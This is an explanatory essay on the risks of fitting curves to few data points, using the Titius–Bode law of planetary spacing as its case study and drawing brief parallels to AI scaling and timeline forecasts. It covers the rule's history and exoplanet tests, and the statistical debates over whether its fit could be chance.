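# Fitting curves to few data points: AI scaling forecasts and the Titius–Bode law of planetary spacing

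## What it means to fit a curve and extend it

The Titius–Bode law is a formula for the distances of the planets from the Sun. Johann Daniel Titius, a German scholar, added it to a book he translated in 1766, and the astronomer Johann Elert Bode repeated it in an astronomical handbook in 1772. Roughly, it puts each planet twice as far out as the one before. It became famous when astronomers found Uranus and then the first asteroid near distances that fit it, and it lost much of its standing when Neptune did not fit. No accepted theory of how planets form yields the formula, and astronomers still disagree about it. Krommydas and Scardigli (2023), in *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems*, sort the opinions into three groups. Some people regard the rule as numerology. Others think it holds only in certain systems, because of how their planets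 formed. The rest see it largely as a by-product of the spacing planets need for stable orbits.

Titius took a few measurements, found a curve that passes close to them, and read a value off the curve where he had no measurement. Forecasters in many fields do the same, including those who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI). How far to trust such a curve depends on how much freedom its maker had in drawing it, and on whether it has since been tested against data its maker had not seen. The planets are a good example for learning to check both, because there are few numbers and nobody disputes them.

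### The formula and the planets

Astronomers give distances in the solar system in astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the Earth's mean distance from the Sun. In those units Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, write the rule as

r = 0.4 + 0.15 × 2^i

Here r is the distance and i is the planet's number counting outward from Venus, so Venus is 1, Earth is 2 and Mars is 3. For Earth, 2^2 is 4, so r is 0.4 + 0.15 × 4, which is exactly 1. Mercury is an exception, with i set to −∞ (minus infinity), which makes 2^i zero and leaves 0.4. The table compares the rule's distances with the actual mean distances in *Planetary Data* from HyperPhysics, an online physics reference. For the asteroid belt, it uses the distance of Ceres, the belt's largest body.

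| Body | i | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.387 | +3% |
| Venus | 1 | 0.7 | 0.723 | −3% |
| Earth | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Mars | 3 | 1.6 | 1.523 | +5% |
| Asteroid belt (Ceres) | 4 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | 5 | 5.2 | 5.205 | 0% |
| Saturn | 6 | 10.0 | 9.582 | +4% |
| Uranus | 7 | 19.6 | 19.20 | +2% |
| Neptune | 8 | 38.8 | 30.05 | +29% |
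| Pluto | 9 | 77.2 | 39.48 | +96% |

The Titius–Bode law is accurate to within about 5% out to Uranus, but it puts Neptune almost a third too far from the Sun and Pluto at nearly double its true distance.

### Counting the choices

The formula has three free parameters, 0.4, 0.15 and 2. A free parameter is a number that the person fitting the curve adjusts until the curve matches the data. Replacing the three numbers with letters gives a + b × c^i, which Hayes and Tremaine call a generalized Bode law. This expression is the functional form, the type of curve assumed before any adjusting starts. Here it is a constant plus a quantity that grows by the same factor at every step. Titius could have tried a different form, such as one in which distance grows with the square of the planet's number, and a finished formula doesn't show which forms its author tried and dropped.

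Other choices do not appear in the formula. Mercury comes just before Venus, so its exponent would naturally be 0, but that would put it at 0.55 AU, 42% too far out. Hayes and Tremaine see no reason for using −∞ instead except that it fits better. Using −∞ also guarantees that Mercury fits, because the formula then reduces to a, which can be set to Mercury's distance. Once a is 0.4 and c is 2, b must be 0.15 to put the Earth at 1 AU. Of the six planets known to Titius, that leaves Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn to determine the factor of 2 and test the result.

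The law fits Jupiter and Saturn only because Titius skipped a place after Mars. Without the gap, Jupiter would have had i = 4 and a predicted distance of 2.8 AU, about half the true figure, and Saturn's predicted distance would also have been about half the true one. Astronomers later found the asteroids in the empty place. Hayes and Tremaine doubt that the belt should count as a planet, since its total mass is far smaller than any planet's.

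Defenders of the rule have had to make excuses for its errors at the outer edge of the solar system. One is to drop Neptune and give its number, 8, to Pluto, which reduces Pluto's error from 96% to 2%. Another is to drop Pluto. *On Bode's law* contains the argument that the law would not apply to Pluto because it is thought to have formed outside the solar system. Even if that is true, it gives the formula little support, because a determined defender can find some special history for almost any body that doesn't fit. From here on, an exception means a data point left out, or a position added, to make a formula fit better.

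Hayes and Tremaine counted the fits that the traditional exceptions allow for nine planets. An analyst may leave out no planets (1 way), one (9 ways), two (36 ways) or three (84 ways), which makes 130 possibilities. The option of one empty place at the widest gap doubles the count to 260, all with the same functional form. For the real solar system, the best of the 260 is the traditional one, which has a gap between Mars and Jupiter and leaves out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto. Its fitted formula, 0.450 + 0.132 × 2.032^i, is very close to the original and describes six planets with three parameters. Bradley Efron, a statistician who studied the law in 1971, thought that a curve of uncertain form with three parameters, ten points and three exceptions took his profession to "the far edge of the known world".

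All these decisions are post hoc choices, meaning choices of formula, data or exceptions that someone makes after seeing the data. People can make them in good faith. In *The Statistical Crisis in Science*, published in American Scientist, Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken describe a researcher who looks at the data, chooses sensible rules for which cases to exclude and how to analyse the rest, and then runs only one test. The result can still look significant when it is not, because other data would have suggested other rules.

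### Data the curve has seen and data it has not

Data used to fit a curve are in-sample, and all other data are out-of-sample. A curve can match its in-sample data well and still predict out-of-sample data badly, as the planets show. Suppose an astronomer knew only Venus, Earth and Mars and fitted r = a + b × c^i to their distances from the Sun. The gap between Venus and Earth is 0.277 AU, and the gap between Earth and Mars is 0.523 AU. In this formula, each gap is c times the one before, so c is 0.523 divided by 0.277, or about 1.89. Solving for a and b gives r = 0.411 + 0.165 × 1.888^i.

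This formula matches all three planets exactly, but it would have matched any three distances whose gaps widen outward. Using it beyond Mars is extrapolation, the use of a fitted curve outside the range of its data. Even if we allow for an empty place after Mars, the formula puts Jupiter 16% too close to the Sun, Saturn 18% and Uranus 24%. The error for Neptune is only 10%, by luck. The formula makes each gap 89% wider than the one before, but the real gap between Uranus and Neptune is only 13% wider than the gap between Saturn and Uranus. The astronomer could not have learned that from the three inner planets.

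This problem is called overfitting. A curve overfits when it has so much freedom that it follows the accidents of its particular data as well as any underlying pattern. A polynomial with nine coefficients can pass exactly through the distances of nine planets and still give an absurd distance for a tenth. Mary Adela Blagg, an Oxford astronomer, came close to overfitting in 1913, when she published a revised spacing law whose correction term was a graph based on the observed distances. Her values for the planets known at the time match the real ones almost perfectly, which was nearly inevitable because the correction was based on those distances.

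Out-of-sample data are the usual remedy, but Erica Thompson, who studies mathematical models, describes their limit in *Escape from Model Land* (2022), in a passage Tong reprints in *Perspectives on Applied Statistics*. When new observations fall within the range of the old ones, an analyst can check a model against them and estimate how well it will keep performing. Outside that range, Thompson argues, the case for the model rests entirely on the modeller's judgement.

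### Why so many forecasts look like straight lines

Charts of planetary distances, like charts of AI progress, often use a logarithmic axis, which gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The statistician John Tukey called such a change of scale re-expression. Its aim is to find a scale on which the pattern becomes simple. *John W. Tukey and Data Analysis* (Hoaglin, 2003) lists re-expression among the main themes of Tukey's methods.

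An exponential is a quantity that grows by a constant factor at each equal step, y = A × B^x. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log A + x × log B

so each step in x adds the same amount, log B, to the height. On a chart with one logarithmic axis, the vertical one, an exponential is therefore a straight line, and its slope gives the growth rate. In a power law, y = A × x^k, the variable x is the number being raised to a power, and the logarithms come out as

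log y = log A + k × log x

A power law plots as a straight line only if both axes are logarithmic, and the slope of that line is the exponent k. Adding a fixed amount to x is enough to multiply an exponential by a given factor, whereas a power law requires multiplying x by a fixed factor, so the increase needed gets larger as x grows.

Planetary orbits provide an example of each. Kepler's third law is a power law in which a planet's period in years equals its distance from the Sun in astronomical units raised to the power 1.5. Applied to the distances HyperPhysics lists, it gives the listed periods of all nine bodies from Mercury to Pluto to within 1%. Newton later derived the law from gravity. The Titius–Bode rule is an exponential with 0.4 added. On a chart with one logarithmic axis, it bends near the Sun, where 0.4 is a large part of the distance, and is nearly straight from Jupiter outward.

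Logarithmic axes also make errors look small. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 40 AU, the rule's error for Neptune spans more than a fifth of the chart's height. On a logarithmic axis covering a hundredfold range, the same error spans about a twentieth.

### What the pattern is compared with

A fit is surprisingly good only if it is better than we would expect if the proposed law were false. A null model describes what the data would look like in that case. For planets, Hayes and Tremaine drew nine distances at random between 0.2 and 50 AU on a logarithmic scale, so that a planet was as likely to land between 1 and 2 AU as between 10 and 20. The analyst then fits the law to thousands of these random systems and counts how many match it as well as the real one does.

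The choice of null model can decide whether a pattern looks significant. Lynch (2003), in *On the Significance of the Titius-Bode Law*, ran a simulation of this type and found that the estimated probability of a chance match was sensitive to the restrictions placed on the imaginary orbits. Cook (2018), in *Linear regression and planet spacing*, noticed the pattern while making plots, fitted a straight line, and got p-values orders of magnitude below what journals require. A p-value is the probability that a null model would produce a pattern at least as strong as the observed one. The usual null model for a fitted line is that the two quantities are unrelated. But planets are numbered in order of distance, so their numbers and distances must be related, and a tiny p-value was almost certain before the calculation began. Cook claimed only a rough pattern, which does exist, but the p-value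 doesn't show whether a random set of planets would have it too.

### Uncomfortable science

Tukey separated exploratory analysis, in which the analyst searches the data freely for patterns, from confirmatory analysis, which measures how strong the evidence for a pattern is. The separation works best when the analyst can explore one set of data and confirm on another. Tukey used the term "uncomfortable science" for cases where this is impossible because someone has to draw a conclusion from a limited sample and no further sample from the same causes will become available.

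The Titius–Bode law is the standard example of a curve fitted to few data points. Astronomers found the rule by trying formulas on the known planets, which left hardly any to test it on, and new planets were discovered decades apart. Only the discovery of planets around other stars has eased the shortage. In the 2025 version of their paper, Krommydas and Scardigli fitted exponential curves to 32 systems with at least five known planets each, including our own. These systems can help show whether regular spacing is common, but they can't confirm the law's constants, 0.4, 0.15 and 2, which are specific to our solar system.

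AI forecasts also have few data points, though some have more than others. Some forecasts use scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's pretraining loss (how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen) to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power. Researchers with enough money can test a scaling law by training another model. Other forecasts track measured ability over time. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR estimates as how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes with 50% probability. New points for these forecasts appear only as companies release new models. Timeline models combine trends with estimates of many other quantities, and run a simulation many times to produce a range of dates for a milestone such as AI that can replace human researchers. The milestone can happen only once, and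 until it does, forecasters can check only the trends and estimates that went into the simulation.

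## The planets the spacing rule predicted, and those it missed

No new planet was discovered in the first fifteen years of the Titius–Bode law, so nobody could test it on new data. In 1766 Titius divided the distance from the Sun to Saturn into 100 parts and put the six known planets at 4, 7, 10, 16, 52 and 100. He knew of no body at 28 parts, between Mars and Jupiter, and assigned the space to undiscovered moons of Mars. Bode, in 1772, thought it should hold a planet. Both passages stop at Saturn, but one more doubling gives 196 parts, or 19.6 AU.

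### Uranus and Ceres

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781 during a survey of stars that had nothing to do with the rule. The planet was a fair test of the rule because Titius had fixed every number in the formula years earlier. Its mean distance from the Sun is 19.2 AU, about 2% from the rule's prediction, even though it is nearly twice as far out as Saturn, the farthest planet Titius had used. Astronomers who had treated the rule as a curiosity began to take it seriously, and Bode urged them to look for the planet it predicted between Mars and Jupiter.

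In 1800 Franz Xaver von Zach, who ran an observatory near Gotha in Germany, organised about two dozen astronomers to divide up the sky and search for the planet the rule predicted at 2.8 AU. Giuseppe Piazzi in Palermo had not yet received his invitation when he came across Ceres on 1 January 1801 while measuring positions for a star catalogue. He was not part of the search, although Krommydas and Scardigli write that he found Ceres by following the rule. Its mean distance is 2.77 AU.

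Zach's colleagues Heinrich Olbers and Karl Harding made the next discoveries, finding Pallas, Juno and Vesta between 1802 and 1807. Their mean distances are 2.77, 2.67 and 2.36 AU, and the rule's value is 19% too high for Vesta. The rule had implied a single planet, but the region contains many small bodies spread over a wide belt. Comparing the rule only with Ceres makes its prediction look more accurate than it was.

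Even so, both of the rule's predictions had now proved correct, and neither had needed a new adjustment. Once Ceres was found, the gap that Titius had left after Mars looked like foresight. Astronomers widely accepted the rule for the next 45 years.

### Neptune and Pluto

By the 1840s Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. Their calculations needed an assumed distance, and both chose one close to the rule's next value, 38.8 AU. In 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin searched where Le Verrier suggested and found Neptune within a degree of the spot.

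Neptune's mean distance from the Sun is 30.1 AU, so the rule's prediction was 29% too high. The error did little harm to the search because Galle only needed to know which direction to look. The rule contributed more directly to finding Neptune than to finding Uranus or Ceres, but Neptune's actual distance discredited it. In 1898 the logician Charles Sanders Peirce used the law in lectures as an example of fallacious reasoning.

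Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto in 1930, during a search that Percival Lowell had begun because he believed another planet was disturbing Uranus. In 1929, the rule placed the next planet after Neptune at 77.2 AU, but Pluto's mean distance is 39.5 AU. Pluto fits the rule if it takes Neptune's place in the sequence, but defenders of the rule made that change only after they knew Pluto's distance, so Pluto counts as a failed prediction.

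### The revisions by Blagg and Richardson

Some astronomers tried to repair the formula. Blagg's version of 1913, whose correction curve came from the observed distances themselves, has the form

distance = A × [B + f(α + nβ)] × 1.7275^n

Here n is the number of the place, and f is a wavy curve that repeats every 360 degrees. A sets the scale of the system, and B sets the relative size of the wave. α sets where on the wave the system starts, and β sets how far along the wave each step moves. Blagg applied the formula to the planets and to the moons of Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus. Each of these four systems has its own A, B, α and β, which makes 16 adjustable numbers. The ratio 1.7275 adds one, and the closest algebraic approximation to f adds at least seven, because it has seven terms with at least one number in each. The total is at least 24, compared with three for Titius. After Blagg allowed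 seven empty places among the moons of Jupiter and Saturn, the bodies known in 1913 filled 29 places in the four systems.

D. E. Richardson, a science writer, published a similar law in 1945, apparently without knowing of Blagg's. It combined a ratio of 1.728 with a wave derived from an ellipse. This ratio is very close to Blagg's, but Richardson and Blagg were fitting the same planets and moons, so the agreement is weak evidence that the law would hold elsewhere. Krommydas and Scardigli fitted plain exponentials, with no wave, and got ratios of 1.71 for the planets, 1.73 for Jupiter's moons, 1.60 for Saturn's and 1.47 for those of Uranus. Blagg could use one ratio for all four systems because her correction curve accounted for the differences.

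Blagg had also suggested that the formula could roughly predict the distances of undiscovered bodies. In 1953 the astronomer Archie Roy came across the forgotten paper, checked the formula against six bodies found since 1913, and reported that all six fitted closely. Four were moons of Jupiter that shared a place with a moon Blagg already knew about, so they were a weak test. The other two were Pluto, which the formula put 6% too far out, and Miranda, a moon of Uranus, which it put 6% too close in.

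Those two matches are some evidence for Blagg's rule. Its predicted distances are on average a factor of 1.73 apart, so a body placed at random would fall within 6% of one of them roughly one time in five, and two bodies would both do so about one time in twenty. The original rule did worse with Neptune and Pluto, though Blagg had Neptune in the data from the start.

### Predictions for other stars

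The solar system had provided about half a dozen real tests of the rule in two centuries. NASA's Kepler space telescope, launched in 2009, found hundreds of other planetary systems in which to test it. Kepler watched for transits, the slight dimming of a star when a planet crosses in front of it.

Bovaird and Lineweaver (2013), in *Exoplanet Predictions Based on the Generalised Titius-Bode Relation*, took 68 systems with at least four known planets, 60 of them found by Kepler. They used a simplified rule for the orbital period, the time a planet takes to go round its star:

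period of planet n = P × α^n, with n = 0, 1, 2 and so on

The rule has two free parameters, P and α, which take different values in each system. It drops the constant 0.4 and the factor of 2, and requires only that each planet's period be a fixed multiple of the one before.

For each system they calculated a misfit score, scaled so that the Solar System scores 1 and a perfect fit scores 0. If a system scored about 1 or lower, they predicted only the next planet beyond the outermost known one. If it scored higher, they tried inserting up to ten hypothetical planets between the known ones and kept the arrangement that gave the largest improvement per planet added. This produced 73 inserted planets in 29 systems and one outer planet in each of the 68 systems, for a total of 141 predictions.

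In the example chosen to illustrate it, the procedure restored both Uranus and the asteroid belt after they were deleted from the Solar System. But when every possible pair of bodies was deleted in turn, it restored the full system only 38% of the time, and with three bodies missing, only 29%. It did better on the tightly packed systems around other stars, where it placed a single deleted planet between the right neighbours every time and predicted its period to within the stated uncertainty in about 86% of cases. However, most of those systems already fitted the rule better than ours does, and in each of them exactly one planet was missing.

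The method is circular because a system that fits the rule counts as support for it, while researchers add hypothetical planets to a system that doesn't fit until it does. Each added planet is an exception like Titius's gap, and it becomes evidence for the rule only if someone finds it.

### The search through Kepler's data

Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched for the predicted planets. They began with the 117 predictions for Kepler's 60 systems and dropped four systems. One was a star that Bovaird and Lineweaver had counted twice under different names, with five inserted planets under one name and six under the other. In another, KOI-1151 (Kepler Object of Interest 1151), the catalogue gave one planet half its true period, and with the right period the system needed no extra planets. In the last two, Huang and Bakos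 could not confirm that the fourth listed planet existed. The rule had called for eleven inserted planets in total in KOI-1151 and these two systems, so some of its predictions may have compensated for errors in the catalogue.

That left 97 predictions in 56 systems, 41 for planets between known ones and 56 for planets beyond the outermost known one. Huang and Bakos removed the transits of the known planets from about three and a half years of brightness measurements and searched the rest for regular dips. They found six new signals, five of which had periods close to predicted ones. The sixth, in KOI-733, matched no prediction.

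| System | Predicted period (days) | Period found (days) | Misfit before | Misfit with new planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOI-719 | 14 ± 2 | 15.77 | 1.35 | 0.49 |
| KOI-1336 | 26 ± 3 | 27.51 | 1.06 | 1.35 |
| KOI-1952 | 13 ± 2 | 13.27 | 3.26 | 0.64 |
| KOI-2722 | 16.8 ± 1.0 | 16.53 | 0.98 | – |
| KOI-2859 | 5.2 ± 0.3 | 5.43 | 1.69 | 1.07 |
| KOI-733 | none nearby | 15.11 | 0.22 | 4.06 |

The new planet turned KOI-733 from one of the best-fitting systems in the sample into one of the worst. In KOI-1336 the planet was where the rule predicted, but the fit got slightly worse because the method had also predicted another planet at 6.8 days, which was not found. The search slightly favoured the rule, because Huang and Bakos applied the same thresholds everywhere but also inspected weaker signals by eye within the predicted ranges.

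### How many planets the search should have found

Kepler could not have seen all 97 predicted planets even if every one existed, so finding five is not necessarily a failure. Huang and Bakos estimated how many Kepler should have seen.

A planet transits only if its orbit is nearly edge-on to us. For a star like the Sun, the largest tilt that still gives a transit is about 1.06° × (period/50)^(−2/3), with the period in days. Planets in the same system orbit in nearly the same plane, and Huang and Bakos took the typical scatter around it to be 1.8°. The chance of a transit is then

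1 − exp(−(largest tilt)² / (2 × 1.8²))

For a planet with a 10-day period, the largest tilt is 3.1° and the chance of a transit is 77%. For a 50-day period, the tilt is 1.06° and the chance is 16%. Adding up these chances for all the predictions, Huang and Bakos expected 22 of the 41 inserted planets to transit, but 11 of the 56 outer ones, which have longer periods.

Smaller planets are also harder to detect, because a planet half as wide blocks a quarter as much light. For each star, they calculated the smallest planet that Kepler could have detected, then used surveys of known planets to estimate what share would be larger than that. This reduced the number they expected to find to 10.7 inserted planets and 4.2 outer ones, about 15 in total. The surveys provide little information about planets smaller than the Earth, so they repeated the calculation with a size distribution that has many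 more tiny planets, down to a tenth of the Earth's radius. The expected total fell to 10. They found three inserted planets and two outer ones.

Huang and Bakos concluded that the rule's predictive power was "questionable". The strength of their evidence depends on the sizes of the predicted planets. If we treat the detections as independent, five or fewer finds would occur well under 1% of the time when 15 are expected, but about one time in twenty when 10 are expected. Their error bars include uncertainty in the tilts but not chance variation in the number of detections. This matters most for eight systems that were already tightly packed but fitted the rule poorly. The rule predicted 20 more planets there, of which Kepler should have seen 4.2, and it saw none. Huang and Bakos say that this rules out the predictions at more than 20 standard deviations. But with 4.2 expected, chance alone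 would give zero about one time in 70, which is respectable evidence but far weaker than 20 standard deviations.

Huang and Bakos also made an argument that doesn't depend on what Kepler can see. If the inserted planets are real, the systems that received them should resemble the systems that fitted the rule without added planets. They compared the ratios between neighbouring periods in the two groups and found that they differed far more than expected by chance (p = 3 × 10⁻¹¹). The insertions had created too many pairs in which the outer planet's period was about 1.5 times the inner one's.

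### The reply and the second list

Bovaird, Lineweaver and Jacobsen (2015), in *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions*, replied that five finds were about what they would expect if the planets existed. They expected two to eleven of the 97 planets (2% to 11%) to be detected, depending on how small planets can be and how strong a signal has to be. They also argued that the rule has no lower limit on mass, because Ceres, with 7% of the Earth's radius, counts as one of its successes.

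That defence is consistent, but anyone free to choose the smallest size can explain almost any number of missing planets, so a failed search is only weak evidence against the rule.

In their reply, Bovaird and colleagues also changed the method. They penalised each arrangement by the square of the number of planets inserted, which addressed the complaint that the first version added too many. The new version dropped some of the failed predictions and kept all the successful ones. They then ranked predictions by their chance of a transit and set a cut-off at 55%, because every confirmed prediction lay above it. About a third of the original predictions were above the cut-off, so counting only those triples the success rate from 5% to 15%. Ranking by transit chance makes physical sense, but they chose the cut-off after seeing the five confirmed predictions, so the 15% is an in-sample figure.

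They applied the new method to 151 Kepler systems and predicted 228 planets, of which 77, in 40 systems, had a transit probability above the threshold. At a detection rate of 15%, about 12 of the 77 should be found. To enlarge the sample, they included systems with only three planets if those systems fitted the rule better than the Solar System does. Fitting the rule's two free parameters to three planets leaves only one data point to test it.

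Some checks have come in since the first list:

- In October 2014, while they were drafting the reply, a catalogue update added a planet to KOI-1860 with a period of 24.84 days, where they give 25 ± 3.
- They also count a planet in KOI-1151 at 10.43 days, against a prediction of 9.6 ± 0.7. That is the period Huang and Bakos had given to the planet with the halved period, so it looks like a corrected entry and not an additional planet.
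- For KOI-351, also called Kepler-90, the second list has five predictions, one of them at 15.4 ± 1.7 days. Krommydas and Scardigli list an eighth planet there, Kepler-90 i, at 14.45 days. The other four places are still empty in their list.
- For KOI-500, or Kepler-80, the list has an outer planet at 14.5 ± 1.3 days, and astronomers later found one at 14.6 days.
- For KOI-408, or Kepler-150, the list puts the next planet at 59 ± 7 days. The next one that astronomers found has a period of 637 days.

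Kepler-150 also shows that the rule can be fitted to an unexpected planet in more than one way. To accommodate the distant planet, Krommydas and Scardigli insert one missing planet, at 145 days. Patricia Lara and colleagues, in *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications* (2020), use the same type of curve on the same five planets but leave room for three missing planets, the first at 65 days. Calculating a success rate for the second list would require a search of all 228 places, like the one Huang and Bakos made for the first.

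### Three discoveries and 97 predictions

The original rule was right about Uranus and Ceres and wrong about Neptune, a record of two out of three. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 9% to 99%, so the record fits both a rule that almost always works and one that rarely does. Counting Pluto as another miss barely narrows the range. For five finds out of 97, the interval is about 2% to 12%.

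The two rates measure different things. In the Solar System, astronomers found a body and then checked whether its distance fit the rule. Huang and Bakos started from the predicted positions and checked whether each held a planet, which gave the rule many more chances to fail. But their low rate reflects both the rule's errors and the planets Kepler could not detect, so it can't be used to judge the rule without knowing how many planets Kepler would have missed. Estimates of how many planets they should have expected to find range from two to 15, mostly because nobody knows how common planets smaller than the Earth are. Better surveys of small planets could narrow that range and make the five finds clearer evidence for or against the rule. The record of 1781 to 1846 can't be clarified by further surveys, because the Solar System has no more large planets to find at those distances.

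## Tests of whether the planetary fit could be chance

Since 1766 astronomers have found only a handful of bodies that could test the rule, so statisticians instead asked how surprising it is that the known distances fit the formula so well. The Journal of the American Statistical Association published two answers, in 1969 and 1971, that used the same planets but differed by a factor of several hundred.

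### Good's calculation

In *A Subjective Evaluation of Bode's Law* (1969), the statistician I. J. Good calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the law is real than if it is an accident. A factor of 1 means that the data don't help in choosing between the two hypotheses. Multiplying the odds someone gave the law before considering the data by the Bayes factor gives the odds they should give it afterwards.

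Hayes and Tremaine summarise a test by Good, whose null model scattered the planets at random, evenly on a logarithmic scale. Good counted the asteroid belt as a planet and left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, leaving seven bodies. Good then divided the Bayes factor by 5, a guess at the right penalty for these exceptions, which gave a final value between 300 and 700 in favour of the law. A factor of 500 would raise a sceptic's probability for the law from one in 1,000 to about one in three.

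Saturn shows where such large numbers come from. The rule puts Saturn at 10 AU. Suppose we count the law as right if the planet is within 5% of that, between 9.5 and 10.5 AU. If the law is false, Saturn could be anywhere between Jupiter at 5.205 AU and Uranus at 19.2 AU. On a logarithmic scale, the chance that it lands in the right range is

ln(10.5/9.5) / ln(19.2/5.205) = 0.100 / 1.305 = 7.7%

If the law is true, the chance of such a match is 100%, so Saturn alone gives a Bayes factor of 1/0.077, or about 13. Several such planets together give a factor in the thousands, although some of them are needed to set the formula's three free parameters and so provide no evidence.

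### Efron's null model

Efron replied in *Does an Observed Sequence of Numbers Follow a Simple Rule?* (1971), mainly by criticising the null model. The gaps between neighbouring planets generally get wider going outward, and the only exception Efron noted was the gap between Neptune and Pluto. (Venus is also closer to the Earth, at 0.28 AU, than to Mercury, at 0.34 AU, but this did not affect Efron's result because the calculation, like Good's, left out Mercury.) Efron proposed a null model in which the planets' distances are random except that every gap is wider than the one before.

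This makes Saturn's position much less surprising. The gap between Ceres and Jupiter is 2.4 AU, so Saturn must now be at least 2.4 AU beyond Jupiter, or 7.6 AU from the Sun. It must also be nearer to Jupiter than to Uranus, which puts it within 12.2 AU of the Sun. The chance of it landing between 9.5 and 10.5 AU rises to 21%, and the Bayes factor from this one planet falls from 13 to 4.7.

With all seven bodies, Efron's Bayes factor was 1.6, and he found no compelling evidence that the law was more than an artefact. Bruce Conway and Richard Zelenka repeated the analysis in *Further Numerical Investigations into the Significance of Bode's Law* (1988). They left out only Pluto and calculated the penalty instead of guessing it. Their Bayes factor was about 1.

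The effect is so large because every curve of the form a + b × c^i with c above 1 has widening gaps. Efron's null model therefore excludes most random systems but none that follow the law exactly. Hayes and Tremaine found that only 0.4% of random nine-planet systems, or one in 250, have gaps that widen all the way out. Restricting the null model to those systems makes each of them 250 times more probable, so the Bayes factor for the law falls by the same factor. Efron's result is 190 to 440 times smaller than Good's. That reduction is of the same order of magnitude as 250, though the two are not strictly comparable because Efron used seven bodies.

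### How much the penalty matters

The penalty of 5 is also open to dispute. Good started with ten bodies (nine planets and the asteroid belt) and left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto. There are 120 ways to choose three bodies out of ten, so if the exceptions could have been any three, and only one choice makes the law fit, a fair penalty is 120. But these three are all at the ends of the sequence, and someone might argue beforehand that a law of spacing is most likely to fail there. There are only four ways to remove three bodies from the ends, so the penalty would be 4, close to Good's guess.

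The table shows the Bayes factor for each combination, calculated from the published results by changing only the penalty. This assumes that Efron kept Good's penalty of 5.

| Null model | Penalty 4 | Penalty 5 | Penalty 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random on a logarithmic scale (Good) | 375 to 875 | 300 to 700 | 13 to 29 |
| Random with widening gaps (Efron) | 2 | 1.6 | 0.07 |

A Bayes factor of 0.07 means odds of about 15 to 1 against the law. The Bayes factor ranges over four orders of magnitude even though the data and the formula stay the same.

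More than a dozen statisticians commented in print on the two papers, and Good was among those who responded to Efron. Hayes and Tremaine later sided with neither. They objected that Efron's null model has no physical basis, and that the only reason given for it was that the law itself implies widening gaps. This is a strong objection if the question is whether the planets are regularly spaced, because the model already assumes much of that regularity. A Bayes factor near 1 means only that the planets fit Titius's formula no better than we would expect for any system with widening gaps. That is still damaging to the formula, which predicts much more than widening gaps.

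### Random systems with stable orbits

Hayes and Tremaine built some physics into their null model. They placed planets at random, as Good had, but discarded every system that broke a rule about how close neighbours may be. Planets that come too close disturb each other's orbits, so astronomers are unlikely to observe such systems.

Most of the rules use the Hill radius, which is roughly the distance from a planet within which its gravity matters more than the Sun's. For a planet of mass M at distance r from a star of mass S, it is

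h = r × (M / 3S)^(1/3)

A planet's Hill radius is about 1% of its distance from the Sun for Earth and 7% for Jupiter. One rule keeps neighbouring planets at least the sum of their Hill radii apart, and others require two, four or eight times that distance. Another rule keeps each pair outside the 2:3 resonance, where the outer planet completes two orbits while the inner one completes three. By Kepler's third law, the outer planet at that resonance is 1.31 times as far from the Sun as the inner one.

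The simulation used nine rules, counting the case with no restriction, and continued until 4,096 systems had passed each one. The table shows five of the rules.

| Rule for neighbouring planets | Average draws to get one valid system | Valid systems with widening gaps |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1 | 0.4% |
| 1 Hill radius each | 1.9 | 0.8% |
| 4 Hill radii each | 19 | 4.5% |
| Outside the 2:3 resonance | 230 | 10.5% |
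| 8 Hill radii each | 2,820 | 11.7% |

The last column supports their objection to Efron, because even under the strictest rule nearly nine in ten valid systems break the requirement that gaps widen. Systems that meet it also fit the law 1.3 to 3 times better than systems chosen for stability, so Efron's null model makes a good fit by chance more likely than the stability rules do.

A rule of this type pushes planets towards a constant ratio. Suppose each planet clears a zone that extends a fraction V of its distance on either side, so that a planet at distance r clears the space from r(1 − V) to r(1 + V). If the planets are packed as tightly as possible, the outer edge of one zone touches the inner edge of the next:

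r₁(1 + V) = r₂(1 − V), so r₂ / r₁ = (1 + V) / (1 − V)

The ratio is the same for every pair, so the distances form an exact geometric progression. A ratio of 1.7 needs V to be about 0.26. With looser packing, the progression is only approximate. The pattern requires interactions only between immediate neighbours, and the zones widen with distance because the Hill radius is proportional to r.

The ratio mostly reflects how many planets there are and how far out they go. Nine planets scattered at random between 0.2 and 50 AU are on average a tenth of the logarithmic range apart. The range spans a factor of 250, so this spacing corresponds to a ratio of 1.74, the tenth root of 250. The ratio that best fits the real planets is 1.71. The two values are close because Hayes and Tremaine chose that range to suit the solar system.

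### How the real planets rank

Hayes and Tremaine scored each system by dividing each planet's error in log distance by the amount that planet would typically scatter at random, then summing the squares. The solar system's quantile is the share of random systems that fit better than it does, so 0.5 is ordinary and 0.01 would be exceptional. They allowed each random system the same 260 fits as the real one.

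When the fit didn't allow a gap, between about 15% and 70% of random systems fitted better than the solar system, depending on the stability rule and on how many planets the fit ignored, so the solar system's fit was unremarkable. When a gap was allowed, as few as about 4% fitted better. In both cases, the solar system generally looked less special as the stability rule got stricter.

They converted the quantile Q into a Bayes factor with a formula that Efron had recommended and that they call rather arbitrary. It includes a factor of 1/4, so that results within about one standard deviation of the average count as no evidence, and a factor of 2/3 as a penalty for considering only geometric laws. Together they make it

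Bayes factor = 1 / (6Q)

For Q = 0.04 this gives about 4. A quantile above one in six gives less than 1, which is evidence against the law. The highest values were about 5, and they came from the systems with no stability rule. Hayes and Tremaine also ran a test that counted the asteroid belt as a planet and allowed no exceptions. The solar system was generally in the best 2% to 10%, and the Bayes factor was between 1 and 8.

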